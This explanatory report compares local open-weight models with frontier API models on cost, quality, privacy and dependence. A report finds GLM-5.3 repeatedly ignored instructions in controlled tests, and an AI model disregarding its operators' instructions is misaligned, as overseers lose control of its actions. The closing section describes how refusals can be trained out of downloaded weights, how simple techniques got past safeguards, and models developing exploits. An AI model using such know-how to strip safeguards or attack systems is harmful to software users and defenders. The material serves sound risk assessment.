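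A router chooses between a small and a large model before either one answers, which avoids a wasted attempt by the small model. In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained routers on about 65,000 human votes between pairs of answers and cut costs by more than half with little loss of quality. But a router doesn't check the output, so it can't catch the small model's wrong answers. The Stanford routing simulation left those errors out.

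It is also hard to predict from the request alone which strong model will answer correctly. Chen tested four routers on a pool of 15 models. The best router reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 90.1% for the best single model. A router based on GPT-5-mini chose the best single model every time. Chen was trying to raise accuracy, so these results don't rule out using routers to save money.

Software has more information for choosing between models if it sees the small model's answers first. In another of Chen's experiments, GPT-5-nano answered each question five times, and the software passed the question to Claude Opus 4.8 if the answers disagreed too much. On questions not used to set the threshold, this was 11.4 points more accurate than dividing questions between the two models at random for the same cost. When Chen added noise to the confidence measure until it was almost useless, the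 advantage shrank to about one point. Comparing the five answers would be harder for an essay question than for a sum.

Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* that a coding agent using a small model tends to finish quickly on tasks it can solve, so a long attempt can be a sign of failure. They simulated a system that starts with the 30-billion-parameter GLM-4.7-Flash and restarts the task on the 355-billion-parameter GLM-4.7 after a failure or a timeout. Based on recorded runs of 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the system solved as many tasks as the large model alone and used 16.4% fewer GPU-hours. A router given each task's difficulty in advance would have saved only slightly more, 17.9%. Both models ran on data-centre GPUs, so someone who runs the small model on a computer they already own could save a larger share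 of the API bill.

A small model that solves fewer tasks can be the better choice for this purpose if its failed attempts waste less time. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues chose GLM-4.7-Flash over Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which had the highest success rate of the small models but took many more turns per task. The method still needs tests, because a timeout can't catch a wrong fix that the model delivers promptly.

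Before paying for an API model, it can be worth letting the local model try again in a different way. Hudes (2026), in *Escalate on Failure*, tested this with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on 225 programming exercises, showing the model the test output after each failure. With its reasoning mode off, the model solved 205 exercises in up to ten tries, 196 of them in the first three. When Hudes turned on reasoning after two to four tries, the model solved 215 to 222, which would have left only 3 to 10 for an API model. Using a second local model for the last two tries gave 219, which was no clear improvement.

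These results are preliminary. Hudes tuned the schedule on the same 225 exercises and ran the no-reasoning comparison only once. The machine, a workstation with two 96 GB graphics cards, was far more powerful than a typical home computer. The same tests decided when to stop and determined the score, so the system could not accept an answer that would be scored as wrong, but most real projects have less complete tests.

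In Hudes's runs with four quick tries followed by four reasoning tries, the model solved 219 and 222 exercises when it started a new conversation at the switch, and 215 to 217 when it kept the old one. The difference is small and could partly be chance. If it holds for API models too, sending them the task with a short note about the local model's failure would work at least as well as sending the whole failed conversation, and would cost less and reveal less to the provider.

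### Letting the API model plan

In planning, the API model may never need to see the material. Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025), in *Minions*, combined GPT-4o with small local models to answer questions about long financial, medical and scientific documents that only the local model could read. It works in three steps:

1. GPT-4o receives the question and writes a short program. On the user's computer, the program cuts the document into pieces and pairs each with a simple instruction, such as to extract the total revenue for 2015 or report that it isn't there.
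2. The local model carries out these instructions, many at a time, and the software drops the pieces in which it found nothing.
3. GPT-4o reads the remaining answers, with the passages that support them, and either answers the question or asks for another round.

| Method | Accuracy | API cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Local Llama model with 8 billion parameters | 44.4% | $0 |
| Free conversation between the two models | 63.0% | $0.008 |
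| Minions, with small separate instructions | 70.9% | $0.042 |
| GPT-4o with the whole document | 72.4% | $0.233 |

The two models did worse in a free-form conversation because GPT-4o gave multi-part instructions, which the small model handled badly. Narayan and colleagues counted local computing as free. Both models are now outdated, and a current small model would probably need less help.

GPT-4o can't detect what the local model overlooks. If a footnote changes the revenue figure and the local model doesn't report it, the final answer will be wrong, and nothing in GPT-4o's input will indicate the error. For the same reason, planning is harder to apply to an unfamiliar codebase than to a document with a predictable layout. The coding tool aider has an "architect" mode that, as Hudes describes it, pairs a reasoning model with another model that makes the edits. But a model can't plan a good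 change without knowing the existing code, so the API model has to read some of it, at the user's expense.

*Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (Dong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the API model writes only the beginning of an answer, stopping after a set number of tokens, and the small model uses this as a hint for its own complete answer. On mathematics problems and short programming tasks, the method cost 33 to 65% less than using the API model alone. On the programming tasks, hints shorter than about 40% of the full answer gave no reliable benefit.

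Hints reduce only the cost of the API model's output, because the model still has to read the whole task. In Pegatron's four weeks with Opus, output made up 6% of the API bill, so shortening it would have saved little. Like reviewing, hints suit short questions with long answers.

### Tests, type checkers and people

A test runs the program and compares its output with a fixed expected result, so it can catch a mistake that every model would make. It also costs almost nothing to repeat. The following table shows several methods applied to the less favourable version of the worked example, with 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per task. It assumes that a person needs three minutes to settle each disagreement and earns $35 an hour, the wage in the Pegatron study.

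| Method | Right answers out of 1,000 | API bill | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model alone | 800 | $0 | – |
| Tests flag 220 tasks and the API model redoes them | 882 | $4.84 | – |
| The API model reviews everything and redoes 220 tasks | 882 | $19.84 | – |
| API model alone | 904 | $22.00 | – |
| Both models answer and a person settles 168 disagreements | Up to 920 | $22.00 | $294 |
| A person checks every local answer | Depends on the person | $0 | $1,750 |

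For tasks this small, the staff time spent checking results costs far more than the API model, so an office that pays for checking would do better to give the checker the most accurate answers available than to save two cents a task. A local model can save more on coding sessions that cost several dollars each, which are also the tasks most likely to have tests.

Tests that the coding model writes itself are less independent. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing the prompts so that coding agents wrote tests or didn't changed success rates by at most 2.6 points. If a model misunderstands the request, its tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding. Having the API model write the tests could help, and it might need only the request and a description of the functions involved.

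A type checker examines code without running it and reports where a function would receive the wrong kind of data. It is fast and works offline, but it can't check whether a program does what the user wanted, and most of Pegatron's repairs with GLM were for faulty logic.

A person can use knowledge that isn't in any prompt. In the import-error example, only someone who knew what the old maintenance script was for would have insisted on checking it. It makes sense to run the free checks first, send the failures to an API model, and reserve human review for changes that could do serious damage.

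### What a cross-check reveals

Many people use local models to keep their material private, but a cross-check sends that material to the provider they wanted to avoid. Reviews and comparisons send every task with its context, so they reveal as much as using the API model for everything. Escalation sends only the tasks the local model fails, which with Hudes's schedule would have been at most 10 of the 225 exercises. In a company, though, the hardest code may also be the most secret. Raschka's audit avoids the problem because the harness he checks is open source.

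Planning can keep most of a document on the local machine, but the passages that answer the question still go to the API model. If the question is about a patient's diagnosis, those passages will contain the diagnosis. Narayan and colleagues state that they don't address privacy.

One partial remedy is a gatekeeper, a small local model that rewrites each message before it leaves the computer. *Guarding Your Conversations* (Uzor, Al-Qudah and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Gemma 2 and Phi-3.5 on a desktop computer with a 24 GB graphics card. The researchers told the local model to keep the meaning but remove names, identity numbers and details that together could identify someone, then sent the rewritten question to GPT-4o. The rewriting added a few seconds to the response time, and GPT-4o's answers stayed similar to its answers to the original questions.

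Uzor and colleagues ran a trial in which 39 students and staff at their university asked health questions that included invented private details. Most participants were convinced that the gatekeeper had removed these details and preserved the meaning of their questions. But the trial had no objective measure of privacy, so this result rests on the participants' impressions. A made-up name typed in for a test is also easier to spot than a detail someone reveals without noticing.

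Even a very good filter misses some sensitive information. Uzor and colleagues cite a tool for medical letters that left only 1.95% of it unmasked. If the tool misses each sensitive detail independently at that rate, a document with 50 of them has about a 63% chance of revealing at least one (1 − 0.9805^50).

Sometimes the API model needs the private information to check the local model's output. It can't assess a dose without the patient's age and other medicines, which together might identify the patient. A gatekeeper can replace passwords and customer names in source code, but the secret may be the method the code implements, which the API model can't check without seeing it.

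A second self-hosted model can review the work without sending anything out, and it may judge at least as well as an API model. On the sentence task in Kohli's study, Qwen3-32B was the most accurate of the nine judges, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen3-32B is an open-weight model that, once compressed, is small enough for a home graphics card. On another set of sentences, Claude did best.

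## Measuring how much work still depends on a frontier model

Raschka considers small local models good enough for many coding tasks, but he still does most of his own coding with Codex and Claude Code. He says he wants to keep up with their new features and that his subscriptions have generous limits, and neither reason concerns quality. His usage records would show heavy use of frontier models, but not how much of the work a local model could have done. To find out whether they need a frontier model or use it out of habit, a person or team would have to try a local model on their own tasks.

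### What usage logs count

A useful log has one line per task, with the type of work, the model, the cost and whether the user accepted the result. Measured dependence on closed models varies greatly depending on whether the unit is tokens or spending. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 209 billion requests that passed through the service in a year. In the week of 9 November, open-weight models handled 73% of the tokens, but closed models received nearly three quarters of the money. These figures imply that closed models cost roughly eight times as much per token on average.

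Agents distort token counts further. In November, API keys that behaved like agents accounted for 79% of all tokens but only 21% of requests. The average agent request in October carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person, because agents keep resending the conversation. A team that measures its dependence in tokens is therefore partly measuring how its harness works. Counting finished tasks, weighted by how long each would take a person, measures that dependence more closely.

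Sorting the log by task type shows which tasks are worth testing on a local model. If small edits make up half the bill, they are the first to try. But a log records only what people asked for. A team that stops attempting large redesigns after moving to a local model will appear less dependent on frontier models only because it is doing less.

### Escalation rates and unnoticed errors

Teams that already try a local model first can count how often they escalate to an API model, but the escalation rate leaves out tasks they never try locally. Suppose developers have 1,000 tasks in a month. They send 300 straight to the API model because they expect the local one to fail, and give the other 700 to the local model. They later escalate 70 of those. The escalation rate is 10%, but the API model worked on 370 of the 1,000 tasks, or 37%. Developers may have sent some of the 300 to the API model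 out of habit, which the team can check by trying the local model on 30 of them picked at random.

The rate also leaves out every error that nobody noticed. One way to estimate these errors is to plant known mistakes in local results and count how many get caught before the work goes further. If people catch 20 of 40, they probably notice about half of all mistakes. The 70 escalations would then correspond to about 140 failures, or 20% of the local tasks rather than 10%. With only 40 planted mistakes the estimate is rough, and anything from about 110 to 200 failures is plausible. Real mistakes may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

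People probably miss a lot of problems in models' work. Agent keys on OpenRouter averaged 112 turns per conversation, with a median of 8.5 seconds between requests. Nobody can read each step at that pace, though some users surely check the finished work. In the Hacker News thread, a developer was pleased with a networking tool, but a commenter found four problems in it in about a day.

The escalation rate may fall because the local model has improved, because people have stopped checking its output, or because they have lost the skill to recognise a bad result after months of not doing the work themselves. Repeating the test with planted mistakes every few months would help to distinguish the first cause from the other two, since only those two would lower the share of mistakes that people catch.

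### Running a second model on the same work

A shadow run finds errors that users would have missed, if the tests are good enough. Before each request, the team saves a copy of the project. The local model gets the same request in that copy, and the team runs the same tests on both models' results but uses only the API model's work. For tasks that send emails or change a live database, the local model needs a simulated email system or database, or it would repeat those actions.

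This method is unfair to the local model in some ways. The team probably wrote its standing instructions for the API model. The user's later messages respond to what the API model did, so only the opening request can be replayed cleanly, and a local model that asks a sensible question gets no answer. Tests written around the API model's solution may also reject a different correct one. Weak tests have the opposite effect, because they miss more errors from whichever model makes more.

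The local model in the shadow run should be the exact copy the team intends to use. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compares open-weight models across hosting companies, which can use different compression, context windows and safety filters. It concludes that a model's name isn't enough to predict how the service will behave. A team that plans to run a 4-bit copy on a 24 GB card will learn little about that copy by testing a full-precision one on someone else's server.

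The API model's results vary too. A forum member in Lee and colleagues' study got wildly different outputs from the same API with an identical prompt. Running the API model twice on some of the tasks shows how often its results differ. Otherwise, a team may assume the local model is better at certain tasks when the API model just did worse than usual on that run.

### A paired test on 200 tasks

Suppose a shadow run covers 200 real tasks, and the API model passes 170 and the local model 150. Because both models did the same tasks, the team can sort the results by which model passed:

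| | Local model passes | Local model fails |
|---|---|---|
| API model passes | 140 | 30 |
| API model fails | 10 | 20 |

Only the 40 tasks on which the results differ affect the gap. Let *b* be the number that only the API model passed, *c* the number that only the local model passed, and *n* the number of tasks:

gap = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n* = (30 − 10) ÷ 200 = 10 points

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n* = √(40 − 2) ÷ 200 = 3.1 points

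95% interval = gap ± 1.96 × standard error = 4 to 16 points

If each model had done a different set of 200 tasks with the same pass rates, the interval would have been wider, about 2 to 18 points.

Suppose the team had decided in advance that the local model could be at most 5 points worse. To pass, the whole interval has to lie below 5. Its upper end is 16, so the local model fails. This means the team doesn't have good evidence that the gap is small enough. The true gap could still be under 5 points, because the lower end of the interval is 4.

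Passing such a test takes a lot of data. If the two models passed equally many of the 200 tasks, and each passed 10 that the other failed, the interval would be −4.4 to 4.4 points and the local model would just pass. If the local model were really 2 points worse, and the two models' results differed on 12% of tasks, the team would need about 1,000 tasks for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under 5 points. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, so it understates the uncertainty if, say, 50 of the 200 are near-copies of one another.

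The margin should depend on how much failures cost. At Pegatron's rate of 15 minutes and $8.75 per repair, a gap of 10 percentage points adds about 88 cents in repairs per task. A local model that fails the test could still save money on long coding sessions that cost several dollars each, as long as somebody notices the failures. For small edits that cost two cents each through the API, repairs from even a 1-point gap would cost more than the API.

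### Splitting the tasks by difficulty

The overall gap can hide two very different results. Here are the same 200 tasks, divided into routine and hard ones:

| Tasks | API model passes | Local model passes | Only API / only local | Gap and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 routine | 133 (95%) | 133 (95%) | 3 / 3 | 0 points (−3.4 to 3.4) |
| 60 hard | 37 (62%) | 17 (28%) | 27 / 7 | 33 points (16 to 50) |
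| All 200 | 170 (85%) | 150 (75%) | 30 / 10 | 10 points (4 to 16) |

The local model now passes the 5-point test on routine work but fails it by a wide margin on hard work. A team with these results could move the routine 70% of its tasks to the local model and keep the API for the rest. The 10-point gap also depends on the mix of tasks. If only one task in ten were hard, the expected gap would be 3.3 points.

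The team has to sort tasks into routine and hard before it sees the results, using only what it knows when a request comes in. If it labels tasks hard because the local model failed them, the model is guaranteed a good score on the "routine" ones. If it tries a dozen ways of dividing the tasks, it will also probably find a group in which the local model does well by luck.

### Comparing outputs without knowing the source

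Much office work has no tests, so people have to judge it. In a blind comparison, the team removes the models' names, puts each pair of outputs in random order, and asks the people who would use the outputs which one they prefer. This prevents someone from marking down an email because a small model wrote it. Blind comparison can also help with code because, as Raschka points out, automatic tests don't measure readability.

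Small comparisons are seldom conclusive. Suppose people prefer the API model's version in 24 of 60 pairs, prefer the local model's in 16, and see no difference in 20. If people had no overall preference, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 16 would still occur about 27% of the time. To reliably detect a 60% preference for one model, the team would need about 200 pairs, not counting ties.

Readers may prefer the API model's summary but still find the local one usable, so the team should also ask separately whether each version is good enough. Judges may prefer a fluent summary with a wrong figure unless they compare both versions with the original document.

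### A trial period without the API

All of these tests leave the API in place. A trial without it also shows how people adapt, how long they wait and which jobs they give up on. Raschka recommends using a local model on one's own work for a day or two, then keeping a few typical tasks and any especially difficult ones for testing later models. A day or two is long enough to discover that a model is too slow or can't use tools, but too short to rule out rarer faults, since a problem that affects one task in 20 has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 tasks.

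The Pegatron study is the closest thing to a longer trial. The developer produced about as much new code without Opus as with it, so a company that measured only output would have concluded that it didn't need the API, but the repairs led to a different conclusion. Peng and colleagues used GLM-5.2, which had the highest SWE-bench Pro score of any open-weight model at the time (62.1%, against 59.0% for MiniMax M3), and ran both it and Opus at maximum reasoning effort. A model small enough to run on a laptop would probably have done worse.

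Short trials can also make a local model look worse than it is. Before giving up Claude for his professional work, Marble (2026) predicted in *There is minimal downside to switching to open models* that his productivity would drop for a while, but he didn't expect this to be a deal breaker. If he is right, the first weeks would overstate the lasting loss of productivity. But people who know they will get the API back next month can postpone their hardest jobs until then, which makes switching look easier than it is.

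A team can reduce these problems by keeping a list of postponed jobs and choosing at random which weeks to work without the API. Blocking the provider's addresses on the office network makes the trial more reliable, because it exposes any program that people forgot was calling the API.

### Reliance that logs miss

A system that makes no API calls can still depend on a frontier model that helped build it. For example, Raschka has a frontier model audit Qwen-Code, and his log of local work wouldn't include that audit. He also turns off automatic updates so that he controls when new code arrives, and each update he installs is a reason to audit the code again.

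Frontier models can also write the local model's prompts, tune its settings or generate its training data. An assistant tuned this way, as in the OpenJarvis experiments, keeps working without the API, but its owner may need the API again to tune the next local model. Grading can also hide reliance, because a team's evidence that it can do without frontier models still depends on one if a frontier model graded the outputs being compared or wrote the tests used to grade them.

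The team can measure some of its reliance on the frontier model by removing that model's help. A person or a local model could rewrite the prompts that the frontier model wrote, and the team could then run the same 200 tasks again. If the local model passes 150 tasks with the frontier model's prompts and 130 with the new ones, 10 percentage points of its pass rate depend on the frontier model's prompts. If the frontier model also grades the outputs, people can grade a random sample and check whether the result changes.

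Users may depend on a company's software more than on its model. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* describes developers who run cheaper models in Claude Code, including models from OpenAI. A log sorted by model would show that they had left Anthropic, but they would still depend on Claude Code, which Anthropic could change to block other models. According to Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, a Claude subscription covers use only in Anthropic's own products. When he connected his subscription to another harness, Anthropic charged him by the token. A subscriber who changes harness may therefore pay more even with the same model.

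### When access was withdrawn

Customers of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lost access to both models on 12 June 2026 because of a US government order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order, which arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, barred all foreign nationals from using the models, and that Anthropic disabled them for everyone the same day. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, but disagreed that this justified a recall.

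The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that in exchange Anthropic promised to search proactively for security problems, work on standards for later models and inform the government of malicious activity. Anthropic was already keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days, which some customers with confidential material may not be able to accept.

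The best-documented fallback was another closed model, since the order didn't affect Anthropic's other models. Cosmic, whose platform runs AI agents for customers, says in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it automatically moved every agent using Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. It reports no downtime but gives no figures on the quality of the work. Opus 4.8 scored about 11 points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-bench Pro, according to Anthropic.

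After the suspension, Cosmic left the agents on Opus 4.8 unless customers switched them back. The share who switched back would be a rough measure of how many needed Fable 5, though some would stay with Opus out of inertia, and others had perhaps used Fable out of habit. The disruption was also milder than it would have been if customers had depended on Fable 5 for longer, since Anthropic had released it only on 9 June and customers had three days to build anything around it.

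Gartner, a research and advisory firm, advised companies not to rely on automatic fallbacks like this one. It recommended choosing a replacement for each kind of work based on how risky the work is, and pausing work that couldn't tolerate lower quality. A company can get the information it needs for that choice from a paired test split by task type, but only if it runs the test before losing access to the frontier model.

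The suspension drew attention to open-weight models. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 a day after Anthropic disabled Fable 5. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, reports that developers and businesses around the world were reassessing their dependence on American technology, and quotes an analyst who saw a rally in Zhipu's shares as a sign of the company's opportunity. The rally reflects investors' expectations and doesn't show how many customers switched.

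Other restrictions have affected narrower groups. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June in a government-controlled preview open to only about 20 organisations, according to Info-Tech's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). In August, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* that OpenAI planned to end the coding tool Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. Cursor's users could still use OpenAI's models through Codex, so they would mainly lose the ability to use them in a familiar tool. Marble left Claude because Anthropic had begun to verify users' identities, and he planned to run open-weight models locally or in the cloud. Raschka mentions that Anthropic had limited its flagship model's performance on language-model research, and he considers this a good reason to be comfortable with open-weight models as a backup.

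Some people who can't get or afford official access use unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) calls these services "shadow APIs", a term unrelated to shadow runs. They claim to pass requests to a well-known model, but customers can't see which model answers. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's official API but only about 37% through the tested resellers. A team that used such a service for the frontier model in a paired test could easily conclude that its local model was just as good. The team should first rerun some tasks on which it already knows the official model's results.

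## What local substitutes mean for capabilities outside controlled deployments

Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 for every customer on the day the government's order arrived because customers could reach the model only through services Anthropic controlled. Nobody can shut off an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 for every user. This permanence benefits someone who uses a local model to rename functions. But it also means that nobody can withdraw the strongest open-weight models, which can now carry out whole attacks on weakly defended test networks.

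### Controls that end with a download

A company that runs an API model handles every request and every answer. It can train the model to refuse, and it can also run classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous requests and block them. Most of its controls depend on running the model itself:

| Control | API model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The provider can strengthen them at any time | They come with the file, but users can remove them |
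| Classifiers | The provider screens every request | They work only if the user installs them |
| Monitoring | The provider can look for patterns across accounts | Only the user sees the requests |
| Bans | The provider can close an account | No account exists |
| Patches | Every user gets them at once | Users can keep the old version |
| Withdrawal | All use stops | Existing copies keep working |

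Developers lose these options permanently when they publish the weights, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A hosting company that runs an open-weight model can still monitor and ban its own customers, but a banned customer can move to another host or download the weights.

Providers' controls fail too. The June order came after someone found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic has since asked outside researchers to report such flaws through HackerOne. These reports help because Anthropic can then change the system that everyone uses.

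A model learns to refuse during training, so its refusals are part of the same weights as its other abilities, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. AISI says this is often easy. *Jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around refusals, are therefore only one way to misuse a downloaded model, and tests that use only jailbreaks show only the minimum an attacker could get from it.

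In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, even when the testers added a public jailbreak. But it never refused any of 10 tasks that asked it to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. Those tasks didn't state a malicious purpose, and a company testing its own software might make the same request. An API provider can at least ask who the customer is, and OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their best models for this work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

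Z.ai added more protection to GLM-5.3, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks, according to Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen. Somebody has to keep running the screening and monitoring systems. Anthropic's researchers report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this result. But AISI, which sells no models, had even less trouble with another Chinese model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of AISI's hacking tasks.

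Model faults, like misuse, can go unseen on a private computer. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) covers tests by the security firm Irregular in which GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. An API provider could notice such a fault across thousands of customers, but someone running a local copy sees only their own sessions.

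### Government tests of hacking skill

AISI measures models' hacking skill with short tasks and cyber ranges. Each short task tests one skill, with difficulty levels from technically minded beginner to expert. The cyber ranges are simulated company networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. An attack on one range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

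In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. CAISI also compared it to Opus 4.6. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index for hacking skills. In December, AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, one of the two models covered by the June order.

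| Open-weight model | Tests | Level with closed models from | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, cyber ranges | November 2025 | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking benchmarks | February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Lee and Barry, hacking index | 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, new cyber ranges | June 2026 | About 5 months |

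Another estimate, from Lyptus Research, puts open-weight models 5.7 months behind closed ones. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the length of the attack tasks that leading models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Because the lag equals one doubling period, open-weight models can handle attacks about half as long as closed models can.

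The December comparison rests on few attempts. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, so the two models could differ a good deal. Neither broke into AISI's hardest range, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had.

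None of these ranges had people defending them, and AISI warns that success there doesn't necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, though this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

Cost makes the lag less reassuring. AISI estimates that, at the developers' own prices, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek 71 times for the price of one Claude run. Repeated runs could help on steps the model sometimes gets right, but not on steps it can never do, and DeepSeek did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model that was seven months older. Lyptus found that one closed model, GPT-5.3 Codex, could complete tasks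 more than three times as long when it could use ten million tokens instead of two million. Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks in December cost about $42 each.

In these comparisons, CAISI turned off the closed models' system-level safeguards, such as classifiers, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Customers therefore get a slightly different system from the one tested. A criminal who can't get past those safeguards gains little from the closed model's extra capability, and an open-weight model four months behind the frontier may be the most capable one available to them.

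### Routine coding skill doesn't predict hacking skill

A local model that can replace an API model in routine programming does not necessarily have the API model's dangerous skills. Kimi K3 scored within half a point of GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which covers ordinary command-line work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether the model could exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The worst outcome for a victim is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The most capable closed models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 on none.

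Chance is unlikely to explain the zero, because a model with a 7% chance of solving each task would fail all 41 only about one time in 20. Kimi K3 still had some hacking ability. In The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, and finished all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. A weakness in hacking can also disappear in a single release. Less than four months after that assessment, Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as Mythos 5 on the newer ranges.

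CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 suggest that the difficulty of a test matters as much as its subject:

| Test by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing known bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 43.8 | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| Hacking puzzles | 32 (estimated) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 65.6 |
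| Developing exploits | – | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

Mythos Preview's score was 1.2 times GLM-5.2's on bug fixes, 1.9 times on rewriting programs and 2.7 times on exploits. The gap was wider on the private programming test than on the hacking puzzles, so open-weight models don't always lag more in hacking than in programming. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek performed about equally in programming, but GLM-5.2 did better on the puzzles and got further into AISI's simulated network.

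Evaluators disagree on whether general ability or hacking skill spreads faster. CAISI placed GLM-5.2 six months behind in general ability and four months behind in hacking. Epoch AI estimated a general lag of four months in May and a hacking lag of six to seven months in October. The two organisations used different tests and counting rules, and Epoch's two estimates cover different models. Training can also change which skill spreads faster. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5.

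The AISI and CAISI results in this section are all for large models. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, August 2026) reported growing concern among researchers about cheaper, more efficient models. But the coding benchmarks that users of small models care about won't show whether a model that can fix an import error can also develop an exploit.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models it tested. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so this is evidence about the model's refusals, not its knowledge of biology.

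### How much time the lag gives defenders

While only a closed model has a dangerous ability, its provider can give defenders access first. The time this leaves them is shorter than the lag:

time to spare = lag − wait for access − time to find and fix flaws − time for users to update

Suppose open-weight models lag frontier models by six months. If defenders wait one month for access, spend three finding and fixing flaws, and need another for users to install the updates, they finish a month before attackers get an equally capable open-weight model. If finding and fixing flaws takes five months instead, attackers have the model for a month before users are safe. These numbers are invented, and the example is simplified to a single batch of flaws, whereas new software brings new flaws every week.

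Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.ai's two-week delay put the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, less than five months after that announcement. Mozilla used the time well, fixing 423 Firefox security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change to more capable models and better techniques for directing them and filtering out false reports.

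Firefox has professional developers and an established way to send out updates, but many organisations can't act as quickly. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of open release, points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

Fixing a flaw can also put users at risk, because developers often publish the corrected code before users receive the update, and the correction shows attackers where the flaw is. Security specialists call the time between publication and update the patch gap. Epoch AI's Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each.

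Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe offline tests in which the model needed no human help. A successful attack let a web page read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The researchers couldn't repeat the result with Chrome, but they think better prompts or a stronger model might succeed.

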